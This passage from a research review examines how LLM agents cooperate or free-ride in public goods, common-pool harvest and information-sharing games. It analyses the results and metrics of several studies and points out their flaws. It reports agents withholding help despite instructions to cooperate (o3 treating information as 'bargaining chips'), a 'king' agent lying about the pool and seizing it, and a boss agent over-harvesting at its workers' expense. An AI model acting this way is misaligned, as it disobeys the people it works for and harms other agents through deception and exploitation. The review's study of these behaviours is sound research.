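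The study, a working draft, covers six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model family. Average contributions rose slightly from round to round at every size, while those of the human comparison group fell by 0.91 tokens per round. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model still gave its usual amount in all but one of the settings Teo tried, whereas a player that worked backwards from the end of the game would have given nothing.

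The option to punish raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens among people, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens among the agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more also received more punishment, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model mostly punished low contributors and its contributions still didn't rise. The agents also didn't retaliate, as punished free-riders sometimes do in human groups. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next.

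Teo also changed the name of the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions, so Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not its name, discouraged giving. However, the name often mattered more than whether agents could punish. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the average last-round contribution was 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". In the 7-billion-parameter model, contributions were 16.0 when the prompt used "fee", slightly above the 15.6 without a sanction. The program counted unreadable replies as zero punishment, so agents may have tried to punish more often than was recorded.

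Agents don't readily propose this kind of punishment when they write their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three environments. Many of their rules included penalties, but always left it to the simulation program or an overseer to apply them. No group proposed that agents pay to punish one another, although rules produced by an evolutionary process did include this.

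This is consistent with the high contributions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found among traditional models, because those groups relied mainly on rewards. In single runs with Llama, the researchers made punishment weaker and then more expensive, and the average contribution stayed between 18 and 19 tokens in both cases. The Llama agents evidently didn't need a strong threat of punishment to keep contributing.

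### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared reasoning models from OpenAI with traditional models from three companies, including OpenAI, so differences between developers could have affected the result. Those differences can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's traditional models also gave more than its reasoning models. But the models also differed in other aspects of their training, and the prompts asked all of them for a written explanation, so even the traditional models did some reasoning.

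Li and Shirado (2025) tested reasoning more directly in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using a single-round public goods game in which each of four players gives everything or nothing and the pool doubles. GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when it first worked through 15 steps. However, GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which gave the model a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

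They also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials each:

| Developer | Gave without reasoning | Gave with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 23 | DeepSeek-R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking: 93 |

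Giving was less common with reasoning in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with reasoning off and on, and it showed a small drop. DeepSeek-V3 withheld in most trials without extended reasoning, but in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, it gave 14.3 tokens on average and never 5 or less, so how generous a model appears can depend on the experiment.

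Reasoning affected punishment less uniformly. In one of Li and Shirado's games, a model could pay to punish someone who had not cooperated with another player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often in this game than their non-reasoning counterparts, and less often when they themselves had been the victim.

Li and Shirado then mixed the two OpenAI models in groups of four that played for ten rounds. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by giving less, as the payoff formula predicts. But all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave 95 per cent of the time at first and o1 gave 20 per cent, but GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and the group's overall rate of giving ended below 50 per cent.

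Results for newer models make it harder to attribute low cooperation to reasoning alone. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than reasoning capability did. Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at almost the same rate with its thinking mode (26.5 per cent) as without it (28.5 per cent).

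A model that cooperates often can still be acting strategically. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds and then never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. These results come from two-player games, so they may not carry over to a group with a shared pool.

Models can also withhold contributions without reasoning at length. Bin Tareaf turned off deliberation mode in all the Qwen3 models, and the largest still gave nothing by the end of the public goods game, while the two smallest gave everything throughout. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models with explicit reasoning switched off. In one of its games, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see 80, while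 Gemma-3-12B stayed at or near 100 per cent throughout.

#### Prompt wording

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate dropped by 58 percentage points. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation rate by 99 points, which is strong evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation in a particular model.

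The prompt for a similar game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives agents the "sole objective" of maximising their own score, which could by itself explain why an agent withholds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts state no goal, but even prompts like these can encourage competition. The history they gave each agent included its rank in every past round, and one of their prompts included the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy".

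To test the effect of wording, the researchers described the game as a community project in which members invest. The share of o1-mini's contributions of 5 tokens or less fell from 69 to 46 per cent. They regard the model's behaviour as largely unchanged because it still gave far less than Llama. But free-riding fell by a third even though the payoffs were the same. Part of the difference may be chance, since this was a single run.

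#### Recall of textbook answers

The original prompt also told the agents that they were in a public goods game. Economics texts in a model's training data will include the standard result that a rational, self-interested player gives nothing, so the model could repeat that answer without working it out. Consistent with this, about 36 per cent of the explanations o1-mini's agents gave for their contributions used equilibrium reasoning, compared with under 4 per cent for the cooperative models. The community-project prompt can't isolate the effect of naming the game, because it removed the name and added encouraging language about collaboration at the same time.

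Recall of textbook findings could equally produce generosity, because textbooks also report that people start by giving about half. Eight of Bin Tareaf's eleven models started at roughly that level.

To separate recall from calculation, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of several other games so that the familiar answer was no longer the best one. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as though the usual incentive to defect at the end still applied. In a bargaining game, players could refuse an offer and receive 40 points instead. Only one of the twelve models consistently refused lower offers and accepted those of 40 or more, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. This evidence comes from a single small model, but it suggests that reasoning training can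 make a model less dependent on remembered answers.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a harmony game, in which cooperating is in each player's own interest. All three cooperated every time, unlike the study's non-reasoning models. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy than the non-reasoning models did.

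The evidence therefore fits a narrower claim than Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make, which is that reasoning often makes a model follow the payoffs more closely, though how much depends on the model and the prompt. In their game, a token given in a full group returns only 0.23 of a token to the giver, so a model that follows the payoffs will withhold unless it expects rewards or punishment to make up the difference. If this account is right, o1-mini should give freely under full pooling, where withholding lowers its own payoff, but none of these experiments tested that.

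## A shared harvest and the index of payoff equality

In a common-pool resource game, the withholder is the agent that harvests as much as the rules allow while the others hold back. Researchers have to infer who held back by looking at the harvests, the state of the stock and the final payoffs. Several studies also report a payoff equality index. A group that destroys its resource together can score as high on this index as a group that cooperates, so a high score alone doesn't show cooperation.

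### GovSim and its successors

The index entered this line of work through GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes who took what, and the agents then talk in ordinary language. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more. The game lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

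A full lake recovers from a catch of 50 tons, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. An agent's gain is the amount it catches. Piatti and colleagues measured the equality of those gains, the survival rate (the share of runs that last all 12 months) and over-use (the share of harvests above the sustainable limit).

The study tested fifteen models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource to the end in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 per cent). More than half of the models failed in every run. Letting the agents talk to one another reduced over-use by 21 per cent.

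A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full 12 months every time, while the smaller models they re-tested collapsed within two months. The earlier 53.3 per cent is consistent with these results because it also covers the pasture and river versions, where models did worse. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, also lasted 12 months. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted all 12 when the prompt included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

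Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group. In one conversation they quote, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons in a month agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent objected. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted 12 months. Groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents usually emptied the lake before discussion could help.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion, using five copies of a Qwen3.5 model, and compared several ways of prompting the model to reason. In one common method, each agent predicts what the others will do and then chooses its best response. This backfired in GovSim because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. In their own method, each agent works out from the rules how the group should divide the resource. This raised survival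 from 32.2 to 85.2 per cent and the group's total catch from 207 to 400 units, out of a possible 600.

These percentages are not comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3 per cent, because "survival" here seems to mean the average share of the 12 rounds that a group completed. One of the weaker methods scored 8.3 per cent in the river version, which is one round in twelve, and its total catch was exactly 100 units, the whole stock. GPT-4o's average of 9.3 months would be about 78 per cent by the same measure, although its agents could talk.

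When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which an agent considers whether the resource is already divided, survival dropped to 58.1 per cent. They explain that the agents then divided the pool's full capacity among themselves instead of the amount it could sustain. Dividing a full lake equally among five agents gives each 20 tons and leaves no fish.

### Eleven models in a symmetric game

The game in Borah's study pays agents for what they leave as well as for what they take. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each agent harvests between $0 and $30, in steps of $3. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for the round is:

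payoff_i = (harvest_i)/3 + (pool left after all harvests)/4

Taking one more dollar earns an agent 1/3 of a dollar and reduces its share of the remainder by 1/4 of a dollar, for a net gain of 1/12. Each of the other three agents loses 1/4, so the group loses 2/3. Within a single round, this is a public goods game in which agents contribute by leaving money in the pool.

The pool recovers fully if the agents together take no more than $60 a round. At that limit, each takes $15 and earns $20. If they took nothing, each would earn $30 a round, and the group would reach the maximum total of $1,440. GovSim doesn't pay agents for restraint, so an agent that never fishes there earns nothing.

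Borah tested eleven models five times each, in groups of four copies of the same model. The prompts explained the rules without encouraging cooperation or greed.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Efficiency | Group's total payoff | Over-use | Payoff equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.809 | $1,052 | 6.7% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0.851 | $1,032 | 0.0% | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 1.000 | $931 | 8.3% | 0.998 |
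| o3 | 100% | 1.000 | $929 | 8.9% | 0.995 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1.000 | $925 | 8.3% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 1.000 | $920 | 8.3% | 1.000 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 1.000 | $920 | 8.3% | 1.000 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 1.000 | $920 | 8.3% | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 1.000 | $901 | 12.1% | 0.996 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 0.663 | $694 | 7.9% | 0.999 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0.750 | $611 | 19.8% | 0.978 |

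Efficiency compares the total harvest with $720, the most a group could take at $60 a round. Borah adapted this measure from GovSim, where only harvests count. It fits the new payoff rule badly, since GPT-4o's groups scored 0.809 but still earned more than any others because they took less.

The payoff equality index barely varies between models. Groups running o4-mini exhausted the pool in three of five runs but still scored 0.978. Gemma's groups earned about a third less than GPT-4o's but scored slightly higher.

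Three models have the same total, $920, and the same over-use figure, 8.3 per cent, or one round in twelve. Over-use here is the share of decisions in which an agent takes more than an eighth of the current pool, its equal part of the sustainable harvest. The figures are consistent with every agent taking $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and $30 in the last. Each agent would then earn $20 a round for eleven rounds and $10 in the last, for a total of $230. The last round has no regrowth to protect, so any single agent gains by taking more, but when all four do so they halve their income for that round.

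If that is what happened, every agent in these groups free-rode in the final round, and the groups' equality score is still 1.000. Efficiency is also 1.000, because its formula does not penalize taking more than $720. Only the over-use figure reflects the free-riding in that round.

The over-use figures are also inconsistent. In a separate analysis, Borah reports that no agent in the symmetric game exceeded its sustainable share, which contradicts the table. The study also quotes a GPT-4o-mini agent that took $18 from a full pool, $3 above its share, although that model's recorded over-use is zero.

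### How the index works

The payoff equality index is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With R_i for agent i's total payoff over the whole game and n for the number of agents, it is:

equality = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of all R_i)

The numerator adds up the differences between agents' payoffs, counting each pair twice. Dividing by total payoffs makes the index independent of scale, so doubling everyone's payoff doesn't change it. If one agent has everything, the index is 1/n, which is 0.25 for a group of four.

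When all agents earn the same amount, every difference is zero and the index is 1, however large or small that amount is. The payoff rule in Borah's game gives these results for four agents that behave identically:

| What every agent does | Rounds before the pool is empty | Each agent's total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing | Never empty | $360 | 1 |
| Takes $15 every round | Never empty | $240 | 1 |
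| Takes $15, then $30 in the last round | 12 | $230 | 1 |
| Takes $30 from the start | 1 | $10 | 1 |

The fishing results of Curvo and colleagues include such a pair. GPT-4o-mini's groups scored 100 out of 100 for equality with the ordinary prompt, when each agent caught 20 tons and the lake was empty after a month, and again with the added warning, when each caught 120 tons over the year. With the prompt translated into Japanese, the model also emptied the lake in a month, but the catch was shared less evenly and equality was 54.4. A reader who took the index as a measure of cooperation would conclude that the agents prompted in Japanese cooperated much less than those given the ordinary prompt, although both groups emptied the lake at the same speed.

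The original GovSim results show the same thing across models. Claude 3 Haiku's groups never got past the first month, while Claude 3 Opus's groups survived in nearly half of their runs, yet their equality scores were almost the same, at 91.0 and 91.4.

### How an over-harvester shows up in wealth

Identical behaviour produces equal scores, but one greedy agent among restrained ones would still be noticeable. Under Borah's rule, the gap in payoffs is a third of the gap in harvests. If one agent takes $30 from a full pool while the others take $15, it earns $21.25 and they earn $16.25 each. An o3 agent calculated that it could gain $1.25 this way, but decided against it because the smaller pool would cost it more in later rounds.

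Such a gap lowers the index only slightly. Suppose all four agents take $15 until the last round, when one takes $30. That agent finishes with $241.25 and the others with $236.25, and equality is 0.996. GPT-4o and Mistral-Large-3 have the same score in the table, so a score this close to 1 does not rule out that one agent exploited the others once.

A much more persistent case occurs in a variant where one agent, the "boss", chooses last, after seeing what the three "workers" took. The boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else. With GPT-5 in every role, the boss exceeded its sustainable share in every round, while the workers did so in only 7.8 per cent of their decisions. The boss typically took about $30 and each worker about $9. The pool survived because the workers took little enough to offset the boss's excess. Equality was 0.938.

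If the boss takes $30 and each worker $9 for eleven rounds, and everyone takes $30 in the last, the payoff rule leaves the boss with $293.25 and each worker with $216.25. The group's total is $942, which matches Borah's reported average, and the equality index is 0.939. So an agent can take almost three times as much as each of its peers and end 36 per cent richer with the index still at about 0.94.

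The equally shared payoff explains this. In an ordinary round, a worker earns $18.75, of which $15.75 is its share of what the group left in the pool. The boss receives the same $15.75, which makes the difference between them smaller relative to their total incomes. The formula gives 0.77 when applied to the harvests alone.

GovSim applies the formula to harvests alone, since its agents have no other income, so a score of 94 there doesn't mean the same as 0.94 in the other simulation. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to groups of four GPT-4o agents. Equality dropped from 94.4 to 71.7 and the survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. Part of the drop in equality may have occurred because the newcomer arrived after three months and had missed those catches.

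### When one agent can take everything

In Borah's harsher variants, the last agent to choose is a "king" that may take the whole remaining pool. In one of them, the king can also announce a false pool size before the three "peasants" choose. Averaged over the eleven models, equality was 4.3 per cent lower with a boss than in the symmetric game, 14.6 per cent lower with a king, and 28.6 per cent lower with a king that could lie. The survival rate fell by 34.5, 72.7 and 87.3 per cent respectively. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no meaningful difference in the two models Borah checked, so the king's power to take what was left seems to matter more than its title.

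Grok-4.1 produced the most unequal result. Its king, when able to lie, took the entire $120 in the first round. The peasants got nothing, and equality was 0.25, the lowest possible score.

However, games under a king can differ greatly and still score close to 1. With an honest king, Grok-4.1's groups scored 0.962 and Gemini-3.1-Flash's scored 0.960. Grok's groups emptied the pool in two rounds and earned $118 in total, whereas Gemini's lasted all twelve and earned $916. In Gemini's groups, the peasants took more than their share in every round, while the king held back until the last round. The index measures the size of the inequality but doesn't show which agent benefited.

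The equality index does pick up some effects that survival misses. Across the six models in Borah's main comparison, letting the king lie didn't detectably shorten the life of the pool, but the king got more of the resource and equality fell by about 0.10.

### Divisions that would hide the over-harvester

An agent that over-harvests in the symmetric game can still end as wealthy as its peers if their total harvests match. An agent's payoff does not depend on when it took its share, but the pool's recovery does. If one agent takes $30 in the first round, another takes $30 in the last, and both otherwise take the same as the rest, the two end equally wealthy. The early harvest leaves $45 in the pool, which grows back to only $90, leaving everyone less to harvest in the second round. The late harvest lowers payoffs only in the last round.

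To hide an agent that took more in total, the program would have to combine the harvests and divide them equally, as under full pooling in the earlier four-rule example. If the four agents in Borah's game shared their harvests this way, each dollar taken would bring every agent 1/12 of a dollar and cost every agent 1/4. If one agent took $30 and the others took nothing, all four would end the round with $25. Equality would be 1, and only the harvest log would show which agent had taken the money. But that agent would have earned $30 by leaving the pool alone, so it would have gained nothing by taking more.

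Pooling the catch in GovSim would do more harm. If one agent caught 60 tons from a full lake and the other four caught none, each would receive 12 tons, 2 more than from a sustainable catch. The lake would then recover to only 80 tons, leaving less to catch in later months. The agents' equal balances would not show that one of them had made this choice for the whole group.

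## Helping teammates at no cost

An agent that gives nothing in a public goods game may do so because it earns more by keeping its tokens, or it may be an agent that would give nothing under any payoff. An agent withholds for gain if it ends with more than it would have had by contributing, and without gain otherwise. To see whether agents also withhold without gain, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which helping costs nothing and the instructions ask for it (*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*). Some models still left many requests unanswered.

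### The information-sharing task

Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. They hold 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can take any number of actions: it can ask others for pieces, send its own, and submit any task it has all four pieces for. Sending a piece copies it, so the sender still has it.

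An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits:

payoff_i = $10,000 × (number of tasks that agent i submits)

Nothing that agent i sends to others appears in this formula. Even if it sends a false value, only the recipient loses revenue. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason to prefer either sending or withholding. But every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate, so an agent that follows them should send whatever the others ask for. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, an agent has to pay for the information it passes on.

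To find out how much a group could achieve, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that plays for all ten agents. It requests every missing piece, sends every piece another agent requests and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, because copies spread during the game and later tasks need fewer requests. The study uses this figure as the ceiling when measuring the models.

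A single agent that never sent anything would badly damage such a group. If each agent starts with ten of the pieces, about 35 per cent of the other agents' tasks need at least one piece that only the withholder has. They can't finish those tasks, and the prompt offers no way to drop one, so most of them soon have two impossible tasks and nothing to submit. If they otherwise play perfectly and keep helping the withholder, they complete fewer than four tasks each on average and end with about $37,000 each, while the withholder completes about 20 and ends with about $200,000.

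However, the withholder would also have ended with about $200,000 if it had sent everything, so its lead comes entirely from the others' losses. It would look like a very successful free-rider in a wealth table, although it gained nothing by withholding.

### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, with five runs per model and the same model in all ten roles. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest, at 79 per cent of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the company's weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. In other versions of the task, o3 reached 15 per cent over 10 rounds, 25 per cent over 30 rounds, and 18 per cent in groups of 20 agents.

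Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and found a correlation of 0.16 with the number of tasks completed. But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

Revenue was also less equal in groups that did badly. The payoff equality index was 0.97 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.79 for o3. A low index doesn't show which agents withheld help, because an agent's revenue depends on the help it receives, not on the help it gives.

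### Separating unwillingness from inability

A group may complete few tasks because its agents don't ask for what they need, don't answer requests or don't submit finished work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

In one version, the program asks the listed holders every round for each piece that an agent is missing, and those agents decide whether to send it. Low output in this version can't be the result of poor requests, so it suggests that agents are withholding pieces.

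In the other version, the program fulfills every request, so an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. Low output here suggests that agents are unable to do the work, because none of them can withhold anything.

| Model | Tasks completed in the ordinary game | Share of ceiling | Share with requests automated | Share with answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 79% | 99% | 89% |
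| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both did badly in the ordinary game, but for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash sent information readily but was poor at getting what it needed. o3 came close to the maximum score when all its requests were answered, but making its requests for it made almost no difference. Yadav and colleagues grouped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini with o3 as models that can do the work but don't help. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were mostly willing and able. DeepSeek-R1 fell somewhat short in both willingness and ability, and GPT-4.1-mini fell far short in both.

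Neither version tests whether a model is able to send pieces. To send one, an agent has to give the piece's exact name, its value and the right recipient, and when requests are automated it has to do this for a new batch of requests every round. In that version, agents also still had to submit their own tasks, and o3's agents submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, so some of the lost output was not caused by withholding.

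The evidence that agents were unwilling to help is weakest for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling when the program took over the requests. If its agents were simply unwilling to send, output should have stayed about the same, as it did for o3. In the ordinary game they answered 95 per cent of requests, or 70 per cent by another count in the same study. They may have been unable to handle the extra requests.

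### What the agents wrote

The prompt requires each agent to explain its strategy every turn in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's entries, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of those from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

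o3's entries often read like notes for a negotiation. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". A GPT-5-mini agent proposed a direct swap. By contrast, a Gemini-2.5-Pro agent planned to build goodwill by first answering the requests it had received.

The search found such phrases in only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's entries. Those runs averaged just 27 tasks, so its agents were doing badly without writing about withholding. This is further evidence that o3-mini's poor results were not caused by a plan to hold back.

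Searching the entries for phrases can't establish intent, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. The prompt's reply format puts the field for these entries after the list of actions, so an agent may be explaining what it has already decided to do. Still, o3's entries match its behaviour in both automated versions, which makes o3 the most convincing case of a capable model withholding help.

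### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the ordinary game. One added an explicit protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit as soon as they could. Another paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and its own earlier thoughts.

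| Model | Tasks in the ordinary game | With explicit protocol | With sharing bonus | With limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
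| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, a much larger effect than it had on any other model. But o3 completed less than half the ceiling number of tasks, and the share of requests it answered rose only from 60 to 69 per cent. With the bonus, an agent gives up $1,000 each time it refuses to share a new piece. If o3 had been withholding only because sharing didn't pay, the bonus should have ended most of the refusals.

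The plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* recommends a protocol of clear instructions for models that struggle to act and a small bonus for those that hold back. The results only partly fit this. GPT-5-mini, which the study classes as able but unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. GPT-4.1-mini struggled most with the work itself, yet the protocol brought its total to only 19 tasks. Because the protocol also tells agents to send what others request, it could help an unwilling agent as well as a confused one.

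### Did the models think they were competing?

An agent that believed it was competing would have a reason to withhold information, even if the real payoff gave it none. The prompt could encourage that belief by listing every agent's revenue and marking the agent's own. An agent that wants to finish ahead of its peers can do so by withholding information they need.

The prompt also uses the word "transfer" for sending and leaves out that the sender keeps its copy, so an agent that took the word literally would expect to lose whatever it sent. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Waiting would be sensible if sending meant giving the piece up. The agent could have discovered its mistake by sending a piece and seeing it still in its own list, but an agent that rarely sends has fewer chances to notice.

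Yadav and colleagues interpret the entries as evidence of deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding, but a deliberate strategy can rest on a misunderstanding. The entries show that o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation, but not why. All eight models received the same prompt, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever wrote this way, so the prompt's wording can't be the whole cause. Some models may be more inclined than others to read it as describing a competition.

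Hiding the revenue list is a partial test. It made little difference to o3, whose output rose from 34 to 42 tasks, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini's output rose by about half, but the experimenters hid other things at the same time, so hiding the revenue list may not have caused the increase. Telling the agents that they keep what they send would be a more direct test, but none of the three changes did this.

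Other experiments confirm that a detail in the prompt can reduce cooperation when nobody stands to gain. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of agents running on different models to agree on a leader or on a member to remove. No agent benefited from any particular choice. When the prompts showed each agent's model family, agents tended to agree with others that shared their label, and the success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. The agents still split by label after the experimenters shuffled the labels, so the cause was the label rather than a similarity between the underlying models.

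### What an agent's failure to contribute can prove

The payoff formula gave the agents running o3 no incentive to free-ride, but many of them withheld help anyway. So if o3 gave nothing in a public goods game, that alone would not show that the payoff was the reason.

However, the formula rules out only a direct gain from withholding information. If agents help only those that have helped them, an agent might get information sooner by refusing to send any until the other side does. This didn't work for o3's groups, whose agents completed about 3.4 tasks each when they could have completed about 20.

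In Borah's shared-harvest game, o3's agents did limit their harvests, but this also protected their own later income, whereas sending information in the information-sharing task helped only the other agents. These results are consistent with a model that acts to increase its own payoff when it can and doesn't reliably help others when its payoff is unaffected, but also with a model that misunderstood the information-sharing task.

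### Newer models

Yadav and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unknown whether these models would share more readily than o3. Other researchers have given them related tasks, but those tasks test ability more than willingness.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including the first three of these. Two copies of a model each saw half of a problem and had to combine what they knew. The weakest models lost about half of the score they got when working alone with all the information, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Pairs often failed because they made up facts, didn't ask each other for missing information or didn't put the two halves together. Each pair received a single score for a joint answer, so neither agent had revenue of its own to compare with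 the other's. Capability may therefore help more when agents have nothing to bargain over.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) put nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, in groups of four. Two agents in each group each held half of the same calculation. All four could save notes in a common store, but the prompt described it as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned the others. Some models never saved their half, and others always did. An agent that saved nothing left its partner without a number it needed, but it can't have been refusing to help, because it didn't know it had a partner.

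GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in all 50 runs when the prompt told them to check the workspace again before submitting, but in just one of 50 runs without that instruction.

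## Hidden effort and a shared team reward

Sending information cost nothing in the task that Yadav and colleagues designed, but in most teams helping takes effort, and the other members may see only what the team produced, not who worked for it. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when effort is hidden and the members must share out the whole output, there is generally no rule for dividing it that leads them to put in the efficient amount of effort.

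### Why sharing the output is not enough

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's article, states the assumptions. Each member chooses a level of effort on a continuous scale. Effort raises the team's output but is costly to the member. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on total output. The payments must add up to that output, a condition economists call budget balance. Effort is efficient when it maximizes output minus everyone's cost of effort.

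In the usual explanation, the team does best when each member keeps working until the next bit of effort costs as much as it adds to output. But a member who receives only a share of that addition stops earlier, when the next bit of effort costs as much as the share. A member would work as much as is best for the team only if it received the full value of what it adds. The team can't pay every member this way, because it would have to pay out the same money several times.

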